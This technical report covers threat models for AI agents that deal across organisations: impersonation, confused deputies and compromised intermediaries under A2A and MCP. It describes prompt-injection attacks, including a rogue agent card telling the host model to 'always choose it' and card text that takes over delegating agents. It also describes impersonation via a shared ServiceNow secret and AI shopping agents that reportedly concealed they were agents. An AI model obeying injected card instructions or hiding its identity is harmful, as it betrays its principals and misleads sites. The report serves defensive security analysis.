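# Threat models for AI agents that work across organisations: impersonation, confused deputies and compromised intermediaries

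## How agents of different organisations connect, and what service authentication checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result. Agents run by different organisations now find each other, call each other's tools and pass tasks along, often through services that neither side runs. A threat model for this arrangement describes who might attack it, what they control at the start and what they want. The attacks fall into three classes: pretending to be someone else, leading a trusted agent to misuse its authority, and taking over an intermediary. Each must defeat or avoid checks that engineers designed for ordinary programs.

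### A purchase between two companies

Suppose a manufacturer needs 2,000 bearings and gives its purchasing agent a budget of €40,000. The manufacturer is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The agent starts without a supplier, so it searches a *registry*, a directory of agents, and finds a bearing supplier's sales agent. Requests to the sales agent pass through a *gateway*, an intermediary that forwards traffic and often holds credentials. A third company operates this gateway. The two agents settle on a price, and the purchasing agent then gives the sales agent authority to charge the manufacturer's account up to €40,000 for parts and freight. This last step is *delegation*, which means passing part of one's authority to another program so that it can act on one's behalf.

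Nobody administers the whole transaction. The manufacturer issues and can revoke its own systems' identities, and the supplier and the gateway's operator do the same for theirs. Each organisation's set of systems is a *trust domain*, and a transaction is *cross-domain* when it involves two or more trust domains with no common administrator. If the sales agent misbehaves, the manufacturer can stop dealing with it but cannot switch it off. The sales agent is the purchasing agent's *counterparty*, meaning another organisation's agent that it deals with.

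Two open standards cover most of how agents connect across organisations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A program that offers tools over MCP is a *tool server*, and the purchasing agent might use one for stock levels, another for past contracts and rival bids, and a third for payments. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both standards, MCP's designers originally had in mind one AI application connecting to a server process on the same machine. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes how MCP has since grown to include deployments with several clients, tool servers and token-issuing servers, and trust relationships that cross organisational boundaries.

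Agent2Agent (A2A) covers dealings between the agents themselves. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Its design assumes that the other agent is opaque. A client can see a task's identifier, its states and its output, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The supplier's agent will probably call its own tool servers over MCP to check stock and prices, and the manufacturer cannot see that work.

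Before a task can start, the purchasing agent needs the supplier's *agent card*, a file that lists an A2A agent's identity, skills, addresses and authentication method. The operator publishes the card at a fixed path on its own domain. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* says operators can also publish cards to a curated registry, but A2A defines no standard registry. It also gives skills no formal meaning. A skill consists of a name, tags and examples, so matching a task to an agent requires either a hand-built routing table or, as Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide, a call to a model.

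Public agent cards are still rare. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, tried both the current and the older card path on 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of web APIs. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers served a card. Lane judged only 10 of the 65 structurally valid, but that figure is unreliable because the grading counted a field called "supportedInterfaces" as an error, while Ghumare describes it as a central change in version 1.0. The count of 65 does not depend on the grading, but it misses cards in private registries or behind a login, so it shows only that few companies were inviting unknown agents to connect from the open web in mid-2026. Several of the valid cards pointed to MCP tool servers, which suggests that some companies are more interested in publishing a card than in using A2A.

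Neither standard's core covers the spending limit.617 Separate work by Google Cloud and PayPal deals with payment authorization alongside A2A. A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or human approval, and a client working for someone else can pass the request up the chain. Ghumare warns that credentials should be sent outside the conversation, since every agent in the chain can read what passes through it, and that the pause doesn't by itself authorize anything.

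### Service authentication, step by step

*Service-to-service authentication* is the usual set of checks by which one program proves its identity to another. Between the purchasing agent and the supplier's systems, these checks would start with the connection. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, encrypts the exchange and lets the client verify the server. The server presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name, and proves that it holds the matching private key. In *mutual TLS*, the client must do the same. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) specifies how a client can use mutual TLS to identify itself, with either a self-signed certificate or one from a public key infrastructure.

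Afterwards, each side knows whose key is at the other end of the connection. In the example, that key may well be the gateway's. If the gateway decrypts traffic to route it, there are two secure connections, one on each side of the gateway, and neither directly connects the two companies. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends end-to-end encryption between client and destination, and gives separate advice for deployments where an intermediary has to decrypt the traffic.

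Permission comes next, usually through OAuth, the standard by which a user or service grants a program limited access without sharing a password. When no user takes part, programs can use the client credentials grant, which Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, sets out in two steps:

1. The client authenticates to the *authorization server*, the service that issues tokens, and asks for an access token. The purchasing agent would do this at the supplier's authorization server, with a secret or key that the two companies had arranged earlier.
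2. The authorization server verifies the client and returns a token, which lasts an hour in Hardt's example.

The client's authentication itself counts as the grant, so there is no third step in which somebody approves the request. The client can also use this method to access resources that belong to someone else, if the owner has arranged this with the authorization server beforehand. Hardt's standard does not specify how to arrange it. The token is therefore good evidence that the manufacturer's program may call the supplier, but no evidence that anyone at the manufacturer wanted this particular call.

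The agent then attaches the token to each request. An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it, so the receiving server needs to check more than whether it is genuine. The authorization server issues each token for a particular service, its *audience*, and only that service should accept it. If the sales agent forwards the purchasing agent's token to a freight company, the freight company's server should refuse it. Otherwise any service that receives a token could use it elsewhere. The token's *scope* lists the kinds of action it permits, so a token for reading quotes cannot be used to place an order.

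Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that servers check both on every request. They also recommend tying the token to its sender, who must then prove knowledge of a secret each time. Someone who steals the token but not the secret cannot use the token. Campbell and colleagues' certificate-bound tokens are one way to tie a token to its sender.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopts much of this, but its *Authorization* (2026) rules make authorization optional. A tool server that supports authorization must verify that each token names that server as its audience, and must neither accept nor pass on any other token. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a tool server calling another company's service needs a separate token for that service. It also notes that tokens can be bound to an audience only if the authorization server supports this.

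| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TLS server certificate | The client has reached the holder of the key for that domain name | Whether the domain belongs to the company the client wants |
| Mutual TLS | Each end holds the key the other expects | What the program at the other end will do, and who stands behind a gateway |
| Client credentials | The caller holds a registered client's secret or key | Whether the principal wanted this request |
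| Audience | The issuer meant the token for this service | Whether the sender is the token's rightful holder |
| Scope | The request is of a permitted kind | Why the caller is making it |
| Sender binding | The caller holds the secret to which the issuer tied the token | Whether someone has misled the caller |

### The attacker behind the baseline

These checks suit the standard threat model for internet engineers, which Rescorla and Korver (2003) set out in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. It assumes that the two communicating machines are uncompromised and that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel" between them. The attacker can read every packet, and can remove, alter or forge packets without detection. Encryption and certificates are a strong defence against such an attacker. Rescorla and Korver considered it extraordinarily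 difficult to protect against an attacker who has compromised one of the machines, though they thought a good design could limit the damage.

Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, argued that this was no longer enough, partly because it had worked so well. With most traffic encrypted, attackers had turned to easier targets, and protocol designers now had to account for endpoints that were compromised, malicious or at odds with their users' interests. The draft expired in January 2021, but its objection applies to the purchasing example, because the supplier's agent is an endpoint whose interests differ from the buyer's even when it is honest.

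OAuth's own guidance has moved in the same direction and considers more than eavesdroppers. Lodderstedt and colleagues list five attackers. One can register as a client and run its own servers alongside the honest ones. Another has obtained a valid token, for example by breaking into a server that receives tokens. The guidance also covers tricks on an honest client. In a *mix-up attack*, a client that deals with several authorization servers sends one server's credentials to another, which the attacker controls. These tricks work through protocol messages, in which a program can compare a field with the value it expects. To defend against the mix-up attack, an MCP client records the authorization server's name before it starts and, if the reply includes a name, compares the two character by character.

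The baseline also makes assumptions that hold for a conventional ordering link between the same manufacturer and supplier. The two companies know each other because they have signed a contract and exchanged keys. The ordering program runs fixed code that somebody has reviewed. An order consists of typed fields (a part number, a whole-number quantity and a price), and the supplier's server rejects anything that does not parse. Permissions follow from identity, so once the server has authenticated the manufacturer's program, it looks up what that program may do.

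### When the caller reads text from strangers

The assumption that the parties are known was already weak before agents. OAuth began with fixed relationships, in which the client knew the servers' addresses from installation. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe how that model broke down as clients began to discover servers and register with them as needed. The purchasing agent goes further by choosing its supplier at run time from a description that the supplier wrote. A signature on the agent card shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's holder signed it. The manufacturer still has to decide separately, as Ghumare notes, whether to delegate anything to the company that holds the key. In *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, Lin (2026) makes the same point about gateway operators, who still have to validate credentials, choose which cards to trust and restrict which remote agents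 their own agents can reach.

Tabata argues that none of this is fundamentally new and that MCP mainly applies known practice to a new setting. Companies have long had to discover authorization servers, keep credentials tied to the server that issued them and manage access for background jobs. The argument is persuasive for tokens and the servers that issue them, but it does not cover a client that holds the correct token and acts on a stranger's instruction.

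A language model makes that possible because it takes in everything as one sequence of text: the manufacturer's instructions, the supplier's card, the sales agent's messages and the output of every tool. The model works out what to do next from the whole sequence. *Prompt injection* is text placed in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, the delivery terms in the supplier's quote might include an instruction for any agent reading them to attach the other bids it has received. A conventional ordering program would store that sentence in a comments field, where it would do nothing, but a model may follow it. Developers can make injection harder by labelling the parts of the sequence and training models to rank them, but they cannot rule it out the way a parser rules out letters in a number field.

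The manufacturer can review the program around the model, and the certificate still identifies that program correctly. But the agent's next request depends on what the model has just read, so neither the manufacturer nor the supplier can predict from the code which requests it will send.

Typed fields also offer much less protection here. A2A messages can carry structured data, and two careful companies could require it for the order itself. But the messages can also carry plain text, files and links, and much of the appeal of agents is that they can negotiate in ordinary language. A paragraph of sales copy can't be checked against an expected value. The exposure begins even before the negotiation. Ghumare points out that the card itself goes into the client model's context, so an attacker can hide instructions in its descriptions and example prompts, and recommends treating the whole card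 as untrusted input.

The supplier's server can still use the purchasing agent's identity to look up what the agent may do, but some requests made under that identity come from the manufacturer's instructions and others from a sentence in a quote. Long tasks make this worse. Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent that meets a tool needing a further permission should request the new scopes together with the ones it requested before, so that it does not lose access halfway through. Late in a long task, the agent may therefore hold every permission that any earlier step required, while the text it reads can come from anyone.

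### Hardy's compiler

The danger of mixing authority from several sources is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

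The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open that file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the bills. No check failed, because the user was also entitled to run the compiler.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse SYSX, because the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output in it. Refusing the billing file by name would protect only that file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, which would have stopped the attack.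 But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file grew until Hardy counted fourteen logical operators in them.

A *confused deputy* is a program that can be led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Security engineers trace the problem to *ambient authority*, where a program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the program's identity. In the compiler's case, the user supplied a name, the system granted permission based on the compiler's identity, and nothing recorded that the name and the permission came from different parties.

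Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that will receive it. The attacker knows the billing file's name but has no capability for it to give the compiler, so the attack fails without the compiler having to inspect names. Hardy's team found that capabilities usually made their systems smaller, despite their fears about storage, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes combined the worst features of both.

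The purchasing agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The manufacturer gave it access to the rival bids, and it reads requests from a supplier that has no such access. A bearer token resembles a capability in that anyone who holds it can use it, but a typical token covers a whole category of actions at a service rather than one object. A permission to pay this supplier for this order, up to €40,000, would be much closer to what Hardy had in mind. An A2A task identifier, by contrast, is only a name, and Ghumare stresses that holding one should not by itself give access to the task.

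Capabilities would help agents less than they helped the compiler, though. Hardy's colleagues could write the compiler so that its statistics routine always used the statistics capability. A language model picks which permission to use after reading text from both sides, and a misled model can pick the wrong one. Giving an agent few permissions at a time still helps, because an agent with no capability for the rival bids during this negotiation cannot leak them, whatever instructions the quote contains. But if the agent has the authority to pay, a persuasive message may still get it to pay too much.

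### Three classes of adversary

*Impersonation* means getting a system to accept a false claim about which agent, user or organisation is acting. The attacker starts as an outsider with a domain, some servers and any facts about the victim that are public or easy to obtain, but without the victim's keys. It wants to receive what was meant for someone else, or to have its commands treated as someone else's. In the purchasing example, an impostor could publish an agent card that gives the bearing supplier's name and description but the impostor's own address, and wait for orders. The certificate for the impostor's domain would be valid. An impostor could also contact the supplier and falsely claim to be the manufacturer's agent or one of the manufacturer's buyers.

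In a confused-deputy attack, the attacker controls some of what the deputy receives, such as a message, a document, a form field or a login request. The attacker may be a stranger or a registered partner whose credentials pass every test. It lacks the authority it wants to use, so it tries to get the deputy to use that authority on its behalf. The supplier who hides a request for rival bids in a quote is one example. Mutual TLS would correctly confirm that the quote came over the supplier's connection. Some cases don't involve a language model. The Model Context Protocol, for example, uses the term for a fault in login flows, where an attacker exploits a tool server that stands between a user and another company's service.

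A *compromised intermediary* is a party in the middle that the attacker already controls when the attack on the agents begins, through a break-in, a poisoned software update or a dishonest operator. It might be the gateway, the registry or a software supplier that holds access tokens for many customers. The attacker can then read and change what passes through it, redirect requests or collect credentials, and one compromise may expose every organisation that relies on it. If the gateway in the example changed the account number on an invoice, both companies' connections would still pass authentication, because each company would be connected to the real gateway.

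A single attack can fall into more than one class. For example, an attacker who controls a registry can list a false agent card, and the purchasing agent will then deal with an impostor. It makes sense to classify such attacks by what the attacker controlled at the start, because that determines which defences could have worked. Vetting a registry's listings can keep out a false card submitted by an outsider, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the registry.

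## Impersonating an agent: self-written agent cards and signed web requests

When two agents first deal with each other, each relies on the information the other supplies about itself. The client reads the provider's agent card, and the provider reads whatever identification comes with the client's requests. An attacker can use an agent card to pose as a good supplier and attract work, or send requests in the name of a well-known company's agent to get into a site that would otherwise block the attacker.

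### How a model picks a partner from cards

According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, an operator must give the agent's name, a description, a version, at least one address, technical capabilities, the formats the agent accepts and returns, and a list of skills. The operator may leave out the organisation behind the agent, the authentication methods and the signature. The sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an academic research assistant, with tags such as "citations" and a sample request for articles on climate change.

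An agent that hands out tasks to other agents is often called a *host agent*. In a simple design, it picks a partner in four steps:

1. The host program downloads the card of every agent on its list.
2. It copies the names and descriptions into one text, together with the developer's instructions and the user's request.
3. A language model reads that text and replies with the name of an agent.
4. The program looks up the agent's address in its card and sends the task there.

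All the model's information about a candidate comes from the candidate's operator. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent compares three bearing suppliers in this way, it is comparing the suppliers' own descriptions of themselves. The comparison leaves out delivery records and past complaints unless the manufacturer's developers add them.

### The SpiderLabs test

In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a consultant on the security company's SpiderLabs team tested whether an agent could win tasks by overstating its abilities. The consultant instructed a host agent to choose the most suitable of four agents based on their cards. One repeated the user's words, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent, whose description claimed it was very good at everything and included an instruction to always choose it. The consultant then asked for the value of one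 pound in US dollars.

The model selected the rogue agent, although its written reasoning went back and forth between that agent and the currency converter. It described the converter as made for exactly this kind of question, and at one point called it the most appropriate choice. But it also wrote that it might have to respect the rogue agent's claim to priority, and that a more versatile agent might cover needs the user had not mentioned.

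Whoever wins a task in this way receives the data that comes with it and can send back a false answer. LevelBlue gives the example of a slightly wrong exchange rate, which the user or another program might then act on. In the purchasing example, the task might include the manufacturer's specifications and budget.

The test is weak evidence of how often this would work. It consists of one question to one model, which LevelBlue does not name. All four agents ran on the consultant's own machine, and their replies were fixed in advance. The setup also used a card address that, according to Ghumare, A2A replaced in July 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

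The rogue description combined a command addressed to the reader, which a filter might catch, with a boast, which is ordinary advertising. The model's reasoning drew on both, so a more useful experiment would test them separately. If the boast alone is enough to win tasks, filtering out injected commands will not solve the problem.

The attacker in this scenario also starts with more access than an outsider. LevelBlue imagines a tester who has broken into one agent on the host's list, perhaps through a flaw in its operating system, and rewrites that agent's card to attract the other agents' traffic. Adding a new agent to the list would have the same effect. Either way, the usual connection checks would pass. TLS would confirm that the host had reached the agent it chose, and mutual TLS would also confirm the host's identity to that agent.

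Nobody had checked the rogue agent's claim that it could convert currency. The host's developers could test each agent and write their own descriptions for the model to read, or they could build a routing table by hand. Both options work best with a small, known set of partners, so they give up some of the benefit of finding new partners at run time.

### Card text that steers its reader

Three second-year students at the Technion in Israel, Shaked Adi, Dvir Elshich and Adar Peleg, investigated what a card could do to the agent that reads it besides win a comparison, which was all the rogue card had to do. Technion's *Faculty Students Exposed A Security Breach In Google's New Communication Protocol* (2025) says they found a vulnerability in A2A that could let an outsider steal information, plant malicious code and control agents. They reported it to Google and planned to present it in October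 2025 at SecTor, a security conference in Canada.

In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen traces the weakness to systems that copy text from an outside agent's card into the instructions of the agent that delegates tasks. An attacker who hides a command in that text can influence much more than the choice of partner, because the delegating agent may hold tools, credentials and the user's trust, all of which the attacker can try to exploit. According to the abstract, the results included denial of service, theft of sensitive data, phishing and spread to other systems, while users saw only normal behaviour.

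The attacker first needs someone to connect the malicious agent. Cohen's group proposed exploiting both users' trust in language models and the models' tendency to make things up. This could work, for instance, if a model recommends an agent that does not exist and the attacker then publishes one under that name.

Cohen's abstract does not name the models or give a success rate. It is reasonable evidence that a card can take over the agent that reads it, at least in a laboratory, but it does not show how many real systems are exposed, which depends heavily on how each host handles card text.

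Whether this is a flaw in A2A is also debatable. The standard delivers the card, but the host's developers decide where its text goes, and they can keep it out of the model's instructions and label it as outside material. LevelBlue also doubts that its own result is the protocol's fault. However, A2A gives skills no formal meaning, so a host that wants to choose among unfamiliar agents has little alternative to showing a model the card's text.

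Service authentication could not have stopped the Technion attack, because the card did come from the malicious agent's operator. TLS would only have prevented changes to the hidden command in transit.

### What a signature on a card proves

A2A version 1.0 allows operators to sign their cards. Two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order, and even a small difference would invalidate a signature, so the operator first converts the card to a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing the data. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, this form includes optional fields only if the operator explicitly set them. The operator signs the result with its private key and attaches the signature to the card. The client rebuilds the canonical form and checks the signature with the operator's public key.

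Someone who tampers with an unsigned agent card could, for example, send calls to another host or remove a requirement to authenticate, according to *Card Signing* in the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents.

Suppose an attacker changes only the address in the bearing supplier's card. The purchasing agent gets a genuine token from the supplier's authorization server and sends it to the attacker, who can then use it at the real supplier. The audience check does not help, because the real supplier is the token's intended audience. Tying the token to the manufacturer's key or verifying a signature on the card would help.

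If the client downloads the card directly from the supplier's domain, TLS protects it in transit, provided the client validates the certificate. The A2A specification recommends this validation but does not require it. A signature is more useful when the card reaches the client through a registry or a stored copy, or when an attacker has changed the file on the supplier's web server without obtaining the signing key.

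A client needs a complete copy of the card to verify its signature. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version with five fields, none of them for a signature, so a client that receives only this version has to fetch the full card first.

Signing a card and verifying its signature are also both optional. AG2 treats them as separate options, and Lin notes that the A2A specification says only that clients should verify signatures when they are present. An attacker who can replace a card may therefore be able to remove its signature too, unless the client already expects that supplier's card to be signed.

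A client also needs to know whose key signed a card. A2A uses the JSON Web Signature format, which lets the signer include an identifier for the key and an address where the public key can be found. An impostor can create a key, publish it, and sign a card that bears the real supplier's name, and the signature will be mathematically valid. Lin argues that a client needs a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow and what to do when someone revokes a key.

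The manufacturer can record the right key for a long-standing supplier when the two companies sign a contract. If the manufacturer's agent found the supplier a minute ago, the manufacturer can usually only link the key to a domain name, which leaves the same gap as a TLS certificate.

Even with the right key, the signature proves only who approved the card, not whether the card is accurate. SpiderLabs' rogue agent could have signed its exaggerated claims, and the Technion students' malicious agent could have signed its hidden command. A signature does make it harder for a company to deny later that it made a claim. If the bearing supplier signs a card that promises a certified product it does not sell, the manufacturer has useful evidence in a dispute, although it may already have paid by then.

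### Requests in a well-known agent's name

A website that receives requests from agents faces the opposite problem. Suppose the bearing supplier also runs a public web shop that admits OpenAI's shopping agent and blocks unknown bots. An unknown bot then has a reason to claim to be OpenAI's. Mutual TLS lets companies that have exchanged certificates verify each other's identity, but a public shop has not exchanged certificates with most of its visitors, so it has traditionally relied on two other clues.

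One clue is the *user-agent string*, a line of text in which a client describes its software. The client can write anything there, so it can impersonate a well-known agent by copying that agent's string. The other clue is the network address. Some operators publish the IP address ranges their agents use, and a site can check each request against them. An address is harder to fake because a client that lies about it will not normally receive the replies it needs to complete a connection.

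Address lists can be unreliable because several services may share a range and ranges change, as Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) points out. If an agent runs in a public cloud, for example, another customer may later receive one of its old addresses. A site with an outdated list could then admit that customer and turn the real agent away. Address lists also don't suit an agent that runs on users' own computers, since it connects from wherever those users are.

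Cloudflare, which protects and delivers traffic for many websites, describes the user-agent string as "easily spoofable". This description doesn't measure how much of a site's traffic is forged. Any measured rate would depend on the method used to identify genuine requests. For instance, a count based on address lists would treat a real agent at a new address as an impostor.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

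Web Bot Auth replaces both clues with a digital signature on each request. It relies on two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. As Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* explains, one draft covers how an operator publishes its keys and the other how its agents use them. Both build on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing parts of a web request that became a standard in February 2024. The process works as follows:

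1. The operator generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed path on its own domain. Cloudflare also has operators sign the directory's responses.
3. For each request, the agent's software signs selected parts, including the domain of the site it is visiting. It adds the signature in one header. A second header lists what the signature covers, which key made it, when it expires and what it is for. A third, which the draft recommends but does not require, gives the address of the key directory.
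4. The website fetches the directory, or uses a stored copy, and finds the key.
5. It checks the signature, the domain, the purpose and the expiry time.
6. If everything matches, the site knows that the request was signed with a key published on the operator's domain. It then applies its own rules on whether to let the agent in.

Several details make the signature hard to forge or reuse. The explainer *web-bot-auth* notes that the draft forbids shared secrets, so a website that can check a signature cannot create one. The key's identifier is a fingerprint calculated from the key itself, as Crawlbase describes. An impostor can copy the identifier but cannot produce a matching signature. Because the signature includes the site's domain, a dishonest site cannot take a request it has received and replay it at another site.

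The expiry time limits replay at the same site. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows an OpenAI request from August 2025 that was valid for one hour. The request also contained a *nonce*, a value meant for a single use, but this only helps if the site records the values it has received.

If the signature covers the domain but not the page or the contents of the request, someone who captures the headers could attach them to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. TLS makes this difficult for an outsider, but an intermediary that decrypts the traffic could do it.

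A site still has to decide which domains it trusts. An impostor could register a domain that resembles OpenAI's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes a proposed plain text list of key directories that websites can import to help with this decision. A site can combine lists from several sources, but a false entry in a list would affect every site that relies on that list.

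Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs its agent traffic and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai verify signatures. Lumar still considers the method niche on the open web, so a missing signature doesn't by itself show that a request is fake. A site can safely reject an unsigned request made in a company's name only if that company signs all of its agents' requests.

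A valid signature identifies the agent's operator but not the user. Thousands of customers may send requests through the same company's agent, and one of them may be a fraudster with a stolen payment card. The signature would also be valid if a hidden instruction on an earlier page had misled the agent. For the bearing supplier's shop, the signature provides roughly the same assurance as client credentials do between companies that already know each other.

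### Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent in a shopper's browser

Web Bot Auth lets operators prove who they are, but it cannot make them identify themselves. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that, according to Amazon, concealed that it was an agent.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI feature called the Assistant, which a user can ask to find or buy something on Amazon. According to the appeals court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It shops in the user's own password-protected account. Amazon's usual checks would pass because the account is real and its owner has asked for the purchase.

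Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

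Amazon argued that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of the store's terms, and that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's own. Perplexity replied that it had not accessed Amazon's computers. It said the only relevant access was by the people using Comet (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

FindLaw reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of worrying less about security than about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements. Amazon denied this and said the Assistant would worsen the shopping experience. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) summarises Perplexity's appeal brief, in which the company warned that platforms could use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install.

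Both sides have a reasonable point about identification. A store that cannot tell agents from people cannot set separate rules for agents, such as extra confirmation before an expensive purchase. But Amazon had already said it would not allow the Assistant in, so an honest label would mainly have got it blocked. Signed requests would make the label harder to forge, but an operator that expects to be blocked could still leave it off and would have the same incentive to do so.

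On 9 March 2026, the trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation whether or not the users had agreed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the injunction on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

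On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how the anti-hacking law applies to such agents. The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under that law because Perplexity did not "access" Amazon's computers in the sense the law requires.

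That reasoning affects whether this was impersonation. A request under the shopper's name is accurate if the shopper is using Amazon with the Assistant as a tool, but it hides who is acting if Perplexity is the one using Amazon. The login data is identical in both cases, so no check on the account can show which is true. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited their decision to the facts of the case and set no broader principles for AI agents.

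Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

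By then Amazon had begun to block another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. Muse's users began seeing a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon can evidently recognise at least some agents that do not identify themselves, but the notices do not show how many it misses or how many human shoppers it blocks by mistake.

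## Impersonating a user to an agent: the ServiceNow flaw of 2025

A flaw in ServiceNow, a cloud platform that large organisations use for IT support and other internal work, let an outsider act in an employee's account without the employee knowing. Perplexity's Assistant, by contrast, shopped in accounts at their owners' request. Aaron Costello, who leads research at the security company AppOmni, reported the ServiceNow flaw in October 2025. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-12420. The attacker posed as an outside service acting on behalf of a user, and needed to know nothing about that user except an email address.

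### Why chat services connect to ServiceNow

Each ServiceNow customer has its own copy of the platform, or *instance*. The platform's chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what a user wants and starts a fixed workflow, or *topic*, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. As AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains, a topic can only follow paths that its developer laid down. Despite its name, Virtual Agent was not originally an AI agent.

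ServiceNow's Virtual Agent API lets employees make requests, such as ordering a laptop, from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. All the outside services send their messages to the same address on the customer's ServiceNow instance. Each message names a channel, which ServiceNow uses to look up a *provider*, a record with the rules for that connection.

Some of these rules concern identity. *Message Auth* authenticates the calling service by a secret. *Auto-linking* then matches the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account, and the conversation runs with that account's permissions. According to ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, Virtual Agent looks up the person's email address from the chat service in its own user table. If it finds a match, it treats the person as authenticated without asking for a login.

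This shortcut is reasonable for a well-run chat service, because the employee has already logged in to Teams and ServiceNow's sample script takes the address from a service's response, not from anything the employee typed. It is safe only if the chat service reports addresses correctly and nobody else can pose as that service.

### One secret for every customer

ServiceNow later added AI agents through its Now Assist AI Agents product. It created new providers for the Virtual Agent API so that other organisations' agents could reach ServiceNow's agents over A2A. It gave these providers Message Auth and auto-linking too.

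All the new providers used the same secret, which ServiceNow shipped to every customer. Anyone who learned it could call the API of any customer where the providers were active. Unlike an OAuth token with a set audience, the secret was not tied to one company's instance.

The providers also accepted whatever email address came with the request. If the address belonged to a real user, the rest of the conversation ran under that user's identity, without requiring a password or second factor.

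AppOmni considered the risk from these two mistakes alone relatively small. Costello could send a message to human support staff in an administrator's name, for instance to request an account for a contractor. But any reply went to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so the attacker could not read it.

### From a chat message to an administrator account

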